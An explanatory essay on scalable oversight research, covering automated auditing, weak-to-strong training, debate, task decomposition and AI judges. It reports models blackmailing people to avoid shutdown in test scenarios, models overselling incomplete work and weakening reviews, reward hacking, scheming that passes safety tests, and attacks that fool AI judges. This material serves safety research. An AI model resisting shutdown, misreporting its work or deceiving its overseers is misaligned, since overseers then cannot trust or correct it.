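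Anthropic already uses models to judge new models, in a process it calls automated auditing. One model tries to make the new model misbehave by putting it into a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the new model could prevent by harming people. A second model then judges the transcript. *Alignment is not solved* reports large improvements on this test between the Claude models of May and November 2025. Early in that period, most models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. The blackmail rate fell to essentially zero after Anthropic added some training data aimed at this kind of behaviour.

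These results show that developers can change a model's behaviour when they can recognise what is wrong with it. Leike describes this as alignment "on easy mode", since people can still understand what the models write. He also admits that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though its scalable oversight research focused on them for much of 2025. Leike thinks automated research can go ahead anyway, because several areas of alignment research have measurable results. Models that lack research taste could try many ideas, discard the unpromising findings and replicate the interesting ones.

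### Putting AI to work on oversight itself

Oversight is one of those measurable areas. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes how copies of Claude looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. The task is checkable because software can score each idea by how much of the performance gap it recovers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the same project, Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue that a general solution would also help with problems that software can't score. If training on this checkable task produced such a solution, developers could use it to train models on fuzzier work, such as deciding the scope of a research project, with people as the weak supervisors.

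Todd similarly argues that if models learned more from each example, it would matter less that checks are slow and expensive, and that finding algorithms that make this possible is probably a checkable task.

Training on checkable tasks still requires someone to decide what to measure. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) considers experiments the most obvious part of alignment research to hand over to current AI, but groups benchmark design with conceptual research, which depends more on judgement. Cotton-Barratt notes that designing the benchmarks is often the hardest part of the work. Anthropic likewise expects evaluation to replace the supply of ideas as the main bottleneck.

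### Capability and honesty are separate claims

People who say that training on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks may mean that a model's skill carries over, or that its honesty and care do. Amodei and Todd are mainly talking about skill. A plan that uses one model to judge the next needs both, because a skilled but dishonest judge could approve bad work.

Training on the invented surveys can teach an agent to analyse data well without teaching it to report problems. The training rewards the agent for finding the right number, so it learns to notice what deleting the blank rows would do, and it may well notice the same thing in the real survey. But it has no reason to volunteer bad news about an invented survey, because the software scores only its estimate, against a known answer. Suppose the client who commissioned the real analysis hopes to hear that the course worked. The agent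 might use the skill it learned in training to realise that the result depends on 1,200 deleted workers, yet mislead the client by leaving this out of its report.

Users already see something like this. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), from the non-profit Redwood Research, describes how work with current models, especially on tasks that are hard to check, can seem to go well until the user discovers that the model had achieved much less than its account suggested.

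Honesty might still carry over from checkable tasks to others, because an honest report means much the same thing in every field and developers can reward it directly on tasks where they know what the agent did. Leike adds that a lying model has to keep its lies consistent, so an overseer can ask the same question in several ways, or compare the model's answer to a whole problem with its answers to the parts. A model that passes enough of these checks is either truthful or "an incredibly consistent liar", and Leike hopes to make lying that consistently too difficult for any existing model.

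The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out a more cautious plan in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (August 2025). Developers would first get a model to follow instructions in situations where it could do no serious harm, and make sure that it wasn't pretending because it expected a test. They would then study how its behaviour changes between situations, until they had good reason to predict that it would also follow instructions where disobedience would be dangerous. Carlsmith says this would take significant scientific progress.

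### What the view still asks of oversight

Even the first step of Carlsmith's plan requires accurately evaluating whether the model followed its instructions, and Carlsmith calls the viability of scalable oversight "a key open question" there. Relying on carry-over reduces the number of tasks that people must judge, but they still have to judge the remaining tasks accurately.

The checkable tasks must not reward bad habits, because these can carry over as well. If the software that scores the agent's analysis of the invented surveys leaves the true effect in a file the agent can open, the agent may learn to search for answers instead of analysing data. Redwood Research describes a possible case of a bad habit spreading. When models set up other models to review their work, they sometimes write instructions that lead to a less critical review. It tentatively attributes this to a general tendency,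 learned in training, to downplay problems.

Developers also need to confirm that carry-over happened. This takes far fewer verdicts than training does, so experts can spend days on each one. By thoroughly checking 200 randomly chosen analyses, they can estimate the agent's success rate to within about 7 percentage points. If developers keep these verdicts out of training, the agent earns no reward for exploiting the experts' mistakes. That protection weakens if developers keep adjusting the agent until it passes.

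Such a check needs experts who can recognise a correct analysis. Leike wrote in 2023 that where no one can, developers would be taking a "leap of faith on generalization", and that a superhuman model would probably detect this. Leike disliked relying on such a leap and suggested combining weak-to-strong training with scalable oversight, so that each could check the other's results.

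## The view that oversight fails on the hardest tasks

Leike suggested that weak-to-strong training and scalable oversight could check each other, but this works only if at least one of them is reliable. Sceptics doubt that either is on the tasks where mistakes matter most. The most detailed version of their argument comes from Bowkis and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate.

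One plan is to use each generation of AI agents to help show that the next one is safe. Some researchers argue that, even if none of the agents tries to sabotage the research, people and agents following this plan could produce a safety assessment that looks convincing but is badly wrong.

### Why safety research is hard to judge

Under this plan, people and agents estimate the probability that the next agent is scheming, which means strategically pursuing a hidden goal. They can't test this directly, because a direct test would give the agent a real chance to do serious harm. Instead they rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the network and experiments on weaker models. Deciding how much this evidence reveals about the next agent is a task that is hard to supervise.

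Other sciences have the same weakness but often recover from it. Bowkis and colleagues note that physicists can test their hypotheses fairly easily and discard the bad ones, while psychologists, whose hypotheses are harder to confirm, correct their errors less reliably. Alignment researchers may get no chance to correct theirs, because if an assessment is too optimistic, a developer may deploy a dangerous agent before anyone finds the mistake. The agents would therefore have to do this work well the first time, a much stricter standard than most research has to meet.

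### Errors that reviewers miss

Training on approval can make review less reliable. Suppose a batch of research reports contains 10 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. They catch 11 of the 20, or 55%. If training removes errors in proportion to how often reviewers catch them, similar reports will then contain 1 obvious error and 8 subtle ones, and reviewers will catch only about 28% of those. The reports have improved, but anyone who still thinks review catches most errors is now wrong. The outcome is worse if the agents also learn to make new subtle errors because these earn approval.

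Bowkis and colleagues expect some of the agents' errors to be unlike human ones. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal its purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not look for it. Agents also produce research faster than people can read it, which puts reviewers under pressure to hurry. If agents start to design the measures that other agents optimise, a flaw in one measure will affect every study that uses it. Some solutions may depend on concepts that people can't follow.

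Current models already oversell incomplete work and cheat more on harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people can still catch many of these errors fairly easily, so the strongest part of this argument is a prediction about future models.

### The judgement that remains after splitting

Developers could try to improve reviewers' judgement by selecting and training them more carefully, making agents point out their important decisions, or having experts deliberate in a structured way. Bowkis and colleagues think these measures would help but probably not enough, which leaves task decomposition as the remaining option.

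In the survey analysis, decomposition worked because the dispute came down to what a blank entry meant, and one line of documentation settled it. A dispute in a safety assessment may have no such line to settle it. One part of the assessment might be to judge how relevant an experiment on a weaker model is to whether the next agent is scheming. An overseer could split this into two questions, whether the two models learn in similar ways and whether a goal that researchers planted behaves like one that arose by itself, but experts could disagree about both.

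Amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate all assume that a person can give a clear and correct verdict on each part of a task. When that assumption fails, errors can spread. For example, misjudging a single experiment could invalidate every safety assessment that cites it.

### Ten papers that share one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues also describe a failure that could occur even if people judged every part correctly. In their example, an agent writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor is not scheming. All ten assume the persona selection model, a theory that a language model learns to play many characters from its training text and that later training selects one of them. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers may be misleading.

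Bowkis and colleagues give no figures, but invented ones show how large the effect can be. Suppose that:

- before reading the papers, a developer thinks the new agent is as likely to be scheming as not
- each paper reports one test, which an agent that isn't scheming always passes
- if the theory is right, a scheming agent passes each test half the time
- if the theory is wrong, a scheming agent passes every test
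- there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong

The new agent passes all ten tests. If p is the probability that a scheming agent would do this, Bayes' rule gives

P(scheming | ten passes) = p ÷ (p + 1)

A scheming agent passes any single test with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. A developer who treats the ten papers as independent would estimate the probability of scheming at 0.55¹⁰ ≈ 0.0025, or about 1 in 400.

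But the theory is either right for all ten papers or wrong for all ten, so the correct calculation is p = 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.101. The probability of scheming is therefore about 9.2%, which is 36 times the developer's estimate.

| Papers, all reporting a pass | Risk of scheming if the papers were independent | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 9.2% |
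| 100 | practically zero | 9.1% |

As more papers of the same kind appear, the developer grows more confident, but the risk hardly falls, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the chance that the theory is wrong.

The mistake in this example is in how the papers' results are combined. Each paper could state openly that there is a 10% chance its theory is wrong, and a judge would be right to approve all ten. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods don't deal with this problem satisfactorily. Debate, for example, breaks a claim into a deductive argument, in which the conclusion follows if every step is true, whereas a safety assessment combines probabilities, and the result depends on how they are related.

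A debater who noticed that the papers share an assumption could still point it out. This would help a great deal, but the judge would then have to make another hard judgement about how likely the assumption is to be wrong and which papers it affects.

Shared theories are only one source of correlation. The agents that write the papers may share weights and training data, and the human reviewers may share biases. Some dependencies appear only among three or more papers, so comparing papers in pairs would miss them. The correlations can also change suddenly. If a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that ruled this out becomes unreliable at once.

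Bowkis and colleagues consider several remedies. Safety engineers already use networks to show how pieces of evidence depend on one another, but these can include only the dependencies that someone has thought of. An agent could pick out a few key papers that would be easier to combine, but people would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent carry out a few new studies that capture the findings of a large body of research. Another agent would read only these studies and try to predict the original research's conclusions, and the accuracy of its predictions would be the new studies' score. People would have much less to check, but the new studies could score well while repeating a false assumption that runs through all the original work.

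### Checking whether skill has carried over

If nobody can judge the hard task, developers might train on an easier one, which Bowkis and colleagues call a training proxy. For example, a developer who wants an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. Both tasks require understanding how models behave, so the skill might carry over. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent can become very good at predicting their results without learning to detect dishonesty.

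To find out, the developer has to judge the experiments that the agent designs. But the developer chose the proxy because nobody could judge those experiments reliably, so the original problem remains. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. Researchers could learn enough about generalisation to predict when a skill will carry over, or find a better way to evaluate the hard task, possibly scalable oversight. Training on checkable tasks therefore cannot fully replace scalable oversight unless researchers come to understand generalisation much better.

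Giving experts days for each verdict removes errors caused by haste, but not a bias they all share. Two hundred careful verdicts with the same bias would give a precise estimate of how often the agent persuades experts, which may be quite different from how often it is right. Testing the agent on problems scientists have since solved would avoid this bias, but only for the kinds of problems people can solve.

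Irving's distrust of generalisation comes partly from experience. In an interview with 80,000 Hours (2026), Irving described working on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that had learned to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. The team then trained it to write poetry, and it readily wrote racist poems. Irving accepts that better models may generalise better, but thinks AI companies rely on this too much. Sparrow's failure was easy to spot, since almost anyone can recognise a racist poem.

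### When models judge their successors

Irving distinguishes two periods in AI development. Until models reach roughly human ability, people can recognise good work, so developers can find a fault, change the training and try again. Beyond that level, models increasingly supervise other models and shape the feedback that trains their successors. The change is gradual, since people could still put more effort into each check or review a model's work after shorter runs. But Irving worries that methods that succeed in the first period may fail in the second, and that developers have no data from the second period to help them foresee this.

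According to Irving, current models can debate for only a couple of turns before their accuracy drops, whereas people can debate for hours. Experiments on today's models therefore can't show how well long debates between much stronger models would work.

Irving uses the board game Go to explain what a weak judge does to a strong learner. A model that trains only against one weak opponent learns moves that beat that opponent, but loses badly to a good player. The interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that a weak judge should then hold back a model's skill as well as its alignment. Irving replied that developers notice a lack of skill. One version of DeepMind's AlphaGo seemed superhuman during development when it played against itself and earlier versions, but a human player beat it easily, so the developers changed something and tried again.

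Developers may not get a second attempt after a failure of alignment. Irving imagines that they get oversight wrong 20% of the time, for skill and for alignment alike. They lose a generation of models if they get it wrong for skill, but the model could take over the world if they get it wrong for alignment. If the failures were independent, developers would have only about a one-in-three chance of getting through five generations without an alignment failure. The 20% is purely hypothetical, but the difference in consequences doesn't depend on it.

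Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, made a similar distinction in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025). He considered current models "pretty well aligned" and expected that developers could deal with any fault they could detect. But he thought developers had faced only the easy version of the problem. Reviewers sometimes needed AI help with long transcripts, but only because the models had done so much, and people could still understand each step. Tasks have become much longer since then, but on this view length alone doesn't make oversight fundamentally harder. It becomes so when people can no longer tell whether the work is good even by examining it directly. Oversight would then have to keep improving without correct answers to test it against.

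Hubinger expects the best evidence for a training method at that stage to come from first trying it on models that researchers have deliberately given a fault. Because the researchers know what the fault is, they can check whether the method works. They must still decide whether the result applies to a more capable model whose faults arose on their own, and Bowkis and colleagues give this kind of decision as an example of a part that remains hard to judge. Hubinger also recommends examining what happens inside the model. He argues that a more capable model may get better at behaving well during a test without necessarily getting better at hiding that it is thinking about the test.

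Christiano expects better graders to help for a few generations of models, but those generations may pass quickly. In his November 2026 interview with Patel, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. As Patel summarises it, Christiano hopes that AI systems will work out how to control superintelligence while AI is rapidly improving itself. People would then have the least time to judge the most important alignment research, which is the situation Bowkis and colleagues warn about.

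Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is even more pessimistic. He made the claim that Irving disputed in August, that aligning superintelligence is beyond current institutions. In gustaf's transcript of their debate, he extends it to anything closely resembling those institutions. The claim is about the people doing the work as well as their methods, so a theorem about debate as an oversight method would not be enough to refute it.

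Even Irving, who is more hopeful, told 80,000 Hours that none of the methods now in use is certain to work at scale, and that AI development should already have slowed down. He is hopeful partly because researchers have explored only a few approaches to alignment. The field is at most about 25 years old, and few people worked on it for most of that time, so he thinks some important ideas may be fairly easy to find.

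### How supporters reply

Supporters of decomposition can answer that the parts of a task only need to be easier to judge than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues agree that splitting is useful when they are, and call it an open question how often this holds in alignment research. But the parts may need to be much easier. Suppose a judge is right about a whole task 60% of the time and splits it into five parts, all of which must be judged correctly. If the judge is right about each part 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the overall verdict is right about 77% of the time. At 90% per part, it is right about 59% of the time, which is slightly worse than judging the task whole.

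Another reply is that much useful work isn't hard to supervise in this sense. People find many mistakes by running programs and using products, and a second survey can contradict a bad analysis of the first. Irving himself expects models to become good at many fuzzy tasks as companies collect more data and have models criticise their own work, although he thinks self-criticism eventually stops working. The sceptical argument applies fully only where judges share a bias and nothing exposes the error in time. Such cases may be a small share of the work people want from AI, but they include deciding whether a more capable model is safe to deploy.

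Irving also thinks a well-designed contest can expose tricks that people would miss. He gives the example of Robert Moses, an official who drafted bills for the New York state government with clauses that gave him power. Legislators noticed the clauses only after passing the bills. A rival as skilled as Moses could have pointed them out before the vote. Developers can also watch an AI system far more closely than anyone could watch Moses, and intervene throughout its training.

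## Whether splitting a task makes it easier to judge

Supporters and sceptics of decomposition agree that it helps when the parts of a task are much easier to judge than the whole, but they disagree about how often real tasks can be split into such parts. Christiano and colleagues' experiments on iterated amplification couldn't settle this, because a program split the tasks, which were small algorithmic puzzles. Later researchers tried decomposition with people, with novels and with the work of AI agents.

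### People who see only a fragment

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes how volunteers worked on programming problems in relay in late 2018. Each player worked on a problem for ten minutes, then left code and notes for a new player who had seen none of the earlier work. The players solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone.

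One player later recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole ten minutes reading. This player got furthest when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Bugs were harder to hand over, because finding one often requires understanding both the problem and the code. The organisers drew few conclusions because they couldn't tell whether the difficulties came from the problems, the teams or the software.

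The relay tested whether people could do work in fragments, and Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) tested whether they could judge it that way. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. True or false, the expert argued for the claim with subclaims, each backed by short quotations. A second expert added quotations to undermine the argument. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw a single step, either the claim with its subclaims or one subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely that step's conclusion was to be true. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

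The experiment covered 49 reviews. Judges who saw only the claim got 55% of them right, little better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 65% when they also saw quotations, and to 69% when they saw both quotations and subclaims. But Ought chose how to combine the judges' estimates after seeing the data, and two other methods gave 59% and 55% with both quotations and subclaims. In the best setting, judges rejected 24 of the 25 false claims, which is what a developer would want from a reward, but they also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones.

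Some false claims survived because the evidence against them was scattered through the text. One was that a film was about high-school activists, supported by quotations from Ebert's review in which he called the characters "kids" and "brats". He meant that they were immature adults. Several of his remarks suggested this, including one that a character had finished college, but no short quotation was enough to show it.

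In other cases, the argument lacked evidence it needed. One argument was for the claim that Ebert was glad a film's political message was spreading despite China's ban on the film. The subclaims established that the film was political, that China had banned it and that Ebert was glad it was spreading. None of them showed that he was glad about the political message, and the review instead praised the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could reply only with quotations, so had no way to point out the gap. Under a more lenient setting, nine false claims passed, and Ought found that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of them.

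### Summarising a book in pieces

OpenAI trained a model by splitting up work that people would otherwise have had to judge whole. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) taught versions of GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words. The model could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 words, so a program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of ten or more, and repeated this until a single summary was left. It also received summaries of what had come before to help it follow the story.

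People wrote example summaries at different levels and compared pairs of summaries written by the model, and these comparisons supplied the reward. Splitting the task made supervision practical, because a worker needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as one of the small jobs took.

Workers tested the result by reading 40 popular books from 2020 that were not in the model's training data and rating summaries of them from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, which human summaries also sometimes received. On average, though, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones and often read like lists of events.

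Some errors arose because the model was given too little of the book at once. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and described it as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues expected similar trouble with mysteries, where the importance of an early detail may become clear only at the end. A slowly growing resentment might be missed entirely if each sign of it is too slight to mention in a chapter summary.

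Models can now read far more at once. In a 2026 experiment on legal work, described below, the judge received whole contracts of up to 183,000 tokens, longer than most novels. Reading the whole text would have prevented the mistake about the dance. Models still need summaries of texts that are too long to read at once, and whoever writes a summary must decide what matters before knowing how the text ends.

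### A million steps without an error

The most striking success of decomposition is on a puzzle called the Towers of Hanoi. A player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg when needed and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In 2025, leading models working alone usually managed only five or six discs. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) got GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model, to make every move of the 20-disc puzzle correctly.

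Each move was a separate task. A fresh copy of the model received the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the discs, and replied with the next move and the new position. The system collected replies until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded replies that were badly formatted or unusually long, because a model tends to produce such replies when its reasoning has gone wrong.

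Suppose that the model gives the right answer with probability p, and that all its errors on a given move are the same. The probability that the right answer is first to lead by k votes is then

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)

If p is 99%, a model that answers each move once will almost certainly make a mistake in the first thousand moves. Requiring a three-vote lead cuts errors to about one per million moves, which gives a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle, and a four-vote lead raises that chance to 99%. GPT-4.1 mini was more accurate than 99%, so a three-vote lead was enough. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task would need few extra votes per step.

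Few tasks would suit the method better. The rules define what a step is, and Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so nobody had to work out how to split the problem. The next copy needs only the position of the discs, whereas the relay players needed ten pages and still got lost. Each move is either right or wrong, and getting every move right solves the puzzle.

The errors were also close to independent. The model answered 10,000 sampled moves twice and got none of them wrong both times. In the full run, though, one move took 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason. Voting corrects occasional errors, but, as with reviewers who share a bias, it makes mistakes more likely on steps where the model usually prefers a wrong answer. One such step would have ruined the run, and they may be common in tasks that are hard to supervise.

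### Splitting the checklist instead of the evidence

Ought's judges and the book model went wrong because each saw only part of the text. A judge that sees the whole text can still have too much to decide. *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* (Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi, 2026) studies AI judges that grade a piece of work against a long list of criteria. It divides the list into groups, called shards, and gives each group to a separate run of the judge, along with the whole piece of work.

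Several runs use more computing power than one, so the comparison included a single judge with the same computing budget as all the runs combined. The tests used legal documents, clinical trial reports and attempts to replicate AI research, all of which experts had already graded. The scores below are Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the experts, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

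| Work and judge | One judge | One judge, full budget | Split checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research replication, 116 criteria, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Legal work, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Clinical trials, 22 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.42 |

A larger budget helped the single judge little, so the obstacle was the number of verdicts it had to give at once. In an audit, overloaded judges reported leaving about three-quarters or more of the criteria unchecked. Splitting the checklist can also make up for using a weaker model. On the research task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.75 with a split checklist, while the stronger Opus 4.6 scored 0.68 when it graded everything at once.

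Splitting a task doesn't help when the judge isn't overloaded. Stronger models gained nothing from splitting the 22 clinical questions, and a judge that reviewed 64 independent code patches at once did as well as one that reviewed them in smaller batches. Very small groups can also lower agreement. On the research task, kappa was 0.86 with groups of 32 criteria but 0.73 with one criterion per run, which also used about 23 times as much input.

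Akinwande and colleagues also tried splitting single criteria into smaller checks, which is closer to what amplification and debate require. This helped on one dataset, where the criteria did break down into checkable pieces, but lowered accuracy on most of the others, including the legal and clinical ones. The experiment therefore supports giving a judge fewer questions at a time, but offers little support for the stronger idea that splitting a hard question makes it easier.

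A split checklist also makes a judge harder to fool by some methods, but not others. In one attack, an AI adversary wrote eight reports about the same research and submitted the one the judge rated highest. On one project, this raised the share of unmet criteria that a single judge accepted from 8% to 30%, while the judge with a split checklist accepted 4%. A second attack, on legal work, made a separate argument that each criterion had been met, and was rewritten after every round to target the remaining rejections. Over five rounds, it got 55% of the unmet criteria past the split checklist at least once, about as many as it got past a single judge. Splitting the list ensures that the judge looks at every criterion, but doesn't supply the counterarguments it needs. Adding an opponent who argued the other side cut the 55% to 39%, although the judge then wrongly rejected between 24% and 31%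 of the criteria that the work did meet.

### Who chooses the parts

In all of these experiments, someone had decided in advance how to split the task. A program cut up the books, the rules of the puzzle defined its moves, and the judges of legal work and clinical trials used professional rubrics and standard questions to know what to look for. A new task may not come with a ready-made split, and the person who wants the work done may not know enough to create one.

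In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) have a model draw up the list by questioning the user. In their example, a person asks an AI system to build a recipe-sharing website and says little more. The model divides the project into a tree of small decisions, such as how visitors log in or how a page should be laid out. It asks the user to choose between options or rank them, and the user may answer "don't know" or "don't care". After each decision, the model records the preference and revises the remaining questions. At the end, it writes a requirements document for the programmer or coding agent to follow.

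Zhou and colleagues tested this on 37 cases taken from real websites. From each site, one model wrote a document describing what its owner might have wanted, and a second model played a non-expert user who had this document in mind. A third model marked which of the listed requirements the new document satisfied, and the "alignment score" is the share satisfied.

| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Free-form chat | Tree of decisions | Gain over chat |
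|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% | 54% |

The 54% improvement that Zhou and colleagues highlight is the relative gain for Gemini 2.5 Pro over free-form chat. It is large partly because chatting with that model produced worse documents than asking the user nothing. Compared with the coding tool, the tree improved Gemini's score by 19% and Claude's by about 4%. Even the best documents missed a third of what the user wanted.

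The simulated users also had an advantage over real ones, because they could consult a complete specification whenever the model asked a question. A real customer may discover what they want only after seeing the website. Still, the method helps establish what the user wants, which the other experiments don't address and which a judge must know to reward good work. It does this before any work begins, when changing direction takes little effort, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the finished code is correct.

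Some questions require expertise that no one person has but that several people have between them. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, consider multiple-choice questions where each option belongs to a different field, such as whether a patient has heart disease or cancer. For each question, they pick one option at random and ask a specialist in that field whether it is the answer. A cardiologist can often rule out heart disease without knowing what is wrong with the patient.

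These partial answers are enough to estimate how often an AI system is right. Suppose there are K options, and q is the share of questions on which the system avoids the option that a specialist has ruled out. Its accuracy A is then

A = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

With four options, a system that avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time is right 70% of the time. Ruling out one option gives less information than giving the answer, so estimating accuracy to the same precision takes 1 + (K − 2) ÷ A times as many labels, where K is the number of options and A is the system's accuracy. At 70% accuracy, that is about four times as many labels for four options and twelve times as many for ten.

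As a reward, this feedback would be noisy but would favor correct answers on average. If the specialists make no mistakes, a correct answer never matches a ruled-out option, while a wrong answer matches it one time in K − 1. Yin and colleagues used the accuracy estimates to guide an automatic search for agent designs, and the designs it found performed better.

The method is more sensitive to the specialists' mistakes, because the formula multiplies them. If there are four options and specialists wrongly reject the right answer 20% of the time, a perfect system would appear to be right only 81% of the time. The method also needs a list of options that fall neatly into separate fields, one of which is right. It has no obvious way to handle an illness that two fields would have to diagnose together, or a research project whose flaw lies in how its statistics bear on its theory.

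### Whether good parts make a good whole

For the Towers of Hanoi, getting every part right guarantees that the whole is right, because a solution is just a series of correct moves. The websites give weaker evidence. When Zhou and colleagues had a coding agent build sites from the documents, the sites based on the tree of decisions met 66% of the requirements, while the sites based on a document written without questions met 34%. Better requirements led to better websites, but the measure was the same list of requirements, so it wouldn't detect a site that had every feature but was unpleasant to use.

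The sharding experiments have a similar gap, because they measure agreement on each criterion but don't test the list of criteria itself. In the survey analysis, if no criterion covers why 1,200 workers disappeared, every verdict can be right and the conclusion still wrong. Even with a complete list, combining the verdicts as though they were independent can mislead, as with the ten papers that shared one theory.

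The book summaries are the best test of this question, because the people who rated them had read the whole book. Their ratings for complete summaries were significantly lower than the ratings for any of the smaller summarising tasks. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulated from one level to the next.

The reward did not penalize errors carried up from lower summaries, because workers compared each summary only with the text the model had been given, which above the lowest level consisted of other summaries. If the summary of a passage invents a marriage proposal, a chapter summary that faithfully repeats it should be rated as fully accurate. Training then rewards a false account of the book even if every worker judges correctly. Small errors can also change the meaning of everything above them, and the theorem about honest debate proved by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras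 in 2025 does not cover splits that are this fragile.

Feedback on the higher levels added little. A model trained only on the opening section of each book, with its passages and one summary that combined them, did about as well on whole books as a model trained at every level. This is encouraging because it suggests that a model can learn from parts of a task and apply what it learned to the whole. Wu and colleagues suspected that feedback on the higher levels was poor, since workers agreed with one another less when the summaries they were given were less coherent, but they couldn't explain why further training made their largest model worse.

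They suggested letting workers look up the original text whenever a summary seemed confusing or contradictory. The worker would then judge the summary against the book, using the lower-level summaries only as an aid. Their models' short context and the extra work for people ruled this out in 2021. A worker who thought to check an invented proposal would catch it, but a fluent summary that left out the growing resentment would give the worker no reason to look.

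## Whether a flaw can be found without checking everything

Debate would add an opponent who is rewarded for pointing out the page that a summary gets wrong, so that the judge has to read only that page. The theory of debate concerns how much work this takes. That includes the number of verdicts the judge gives, the defender's work in splitting a claim into subclaims, and the opponent's work in finding a false subclaim.

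### Debaters with unlimited computing power

Irving and colleagues showed in 2018 that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE with little computation by the judge, but they put no limit on the debaters' computing power.

In the prime-counting game, each time a lying defender splits the range, the opponent has to say which half has the wrong count. An opponent who can count the primes in each half will know. One who can't has to guess correctly about 20 times in a row, which happens about once in a million debates. If any guess is wrong, the debate ends on a true statement and the liar wins.

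### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found that dishonest debaters can exploit arguments that both debaters know contain an error somewhere, but in which neither can find it with reasonable effort. The paper calls these obfuscated arguments.

A quick test can show that a 600-digit product of two large primes isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and there is no publicly known way to find them in a reasonable time. In a debate about such a number, a dishonest debater claims that it is prime, and argues that it has no factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these subclaims is false but can't say which. Splitting the ranges further doesn't help, because the debate almost always ends on a small range that contains no factor, and the judge sees the dishonest debater proved right.

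Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to work, because the honest debater could explain that the quick test is much easier to verify than a search for factors. They were more concerned by their experiments, in which people debated physics questions before human judges. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they studied.

The debater can use this method without knowing where the flaw is. They pick a relevant subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. They argue that the subclaim supports the answer, then defend the subclaim in the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has assumed enough falsehoods to support almost anything.

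Honest arguments looked much the same. Two had around 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out, and a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. In both kinds of debate, one side said the argument was probably sound and the other said it probably contained an error somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would expose its flaws. The argument has to be either small enough to search or robust, meaning that its conclusion is wrong only if many of its parts are wrong. Later protocols develop one or the other.

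### Writing out the whole argument

The 2023 protocol, doubly-efficient debate, takes the first option. It is "doubly efficient" because it limits both the honest debater's work and the judge's. The defender writes out every step of the argument in a form that people could check. The opponent points to one step, and the judge rules only on that. Obfuscation fails because the opponent can test each step against a prediction of what a person would say. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest side can always win with little more work than the task itself takes, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. If human verdicts are consistent, the judge has to give only one verdict, however long the argument is.

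People often disagree, so the protocol also has a version for noisy verdicts. Suppose a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and must leave out studies with clear flaws. The defender predicts that 75% of people would call a certain study clearly flawed, and the opponent disputes this. The judge's side then asks a sample of people, and the defender wins if the share who call the study clearly flawed is close enough to 75%.

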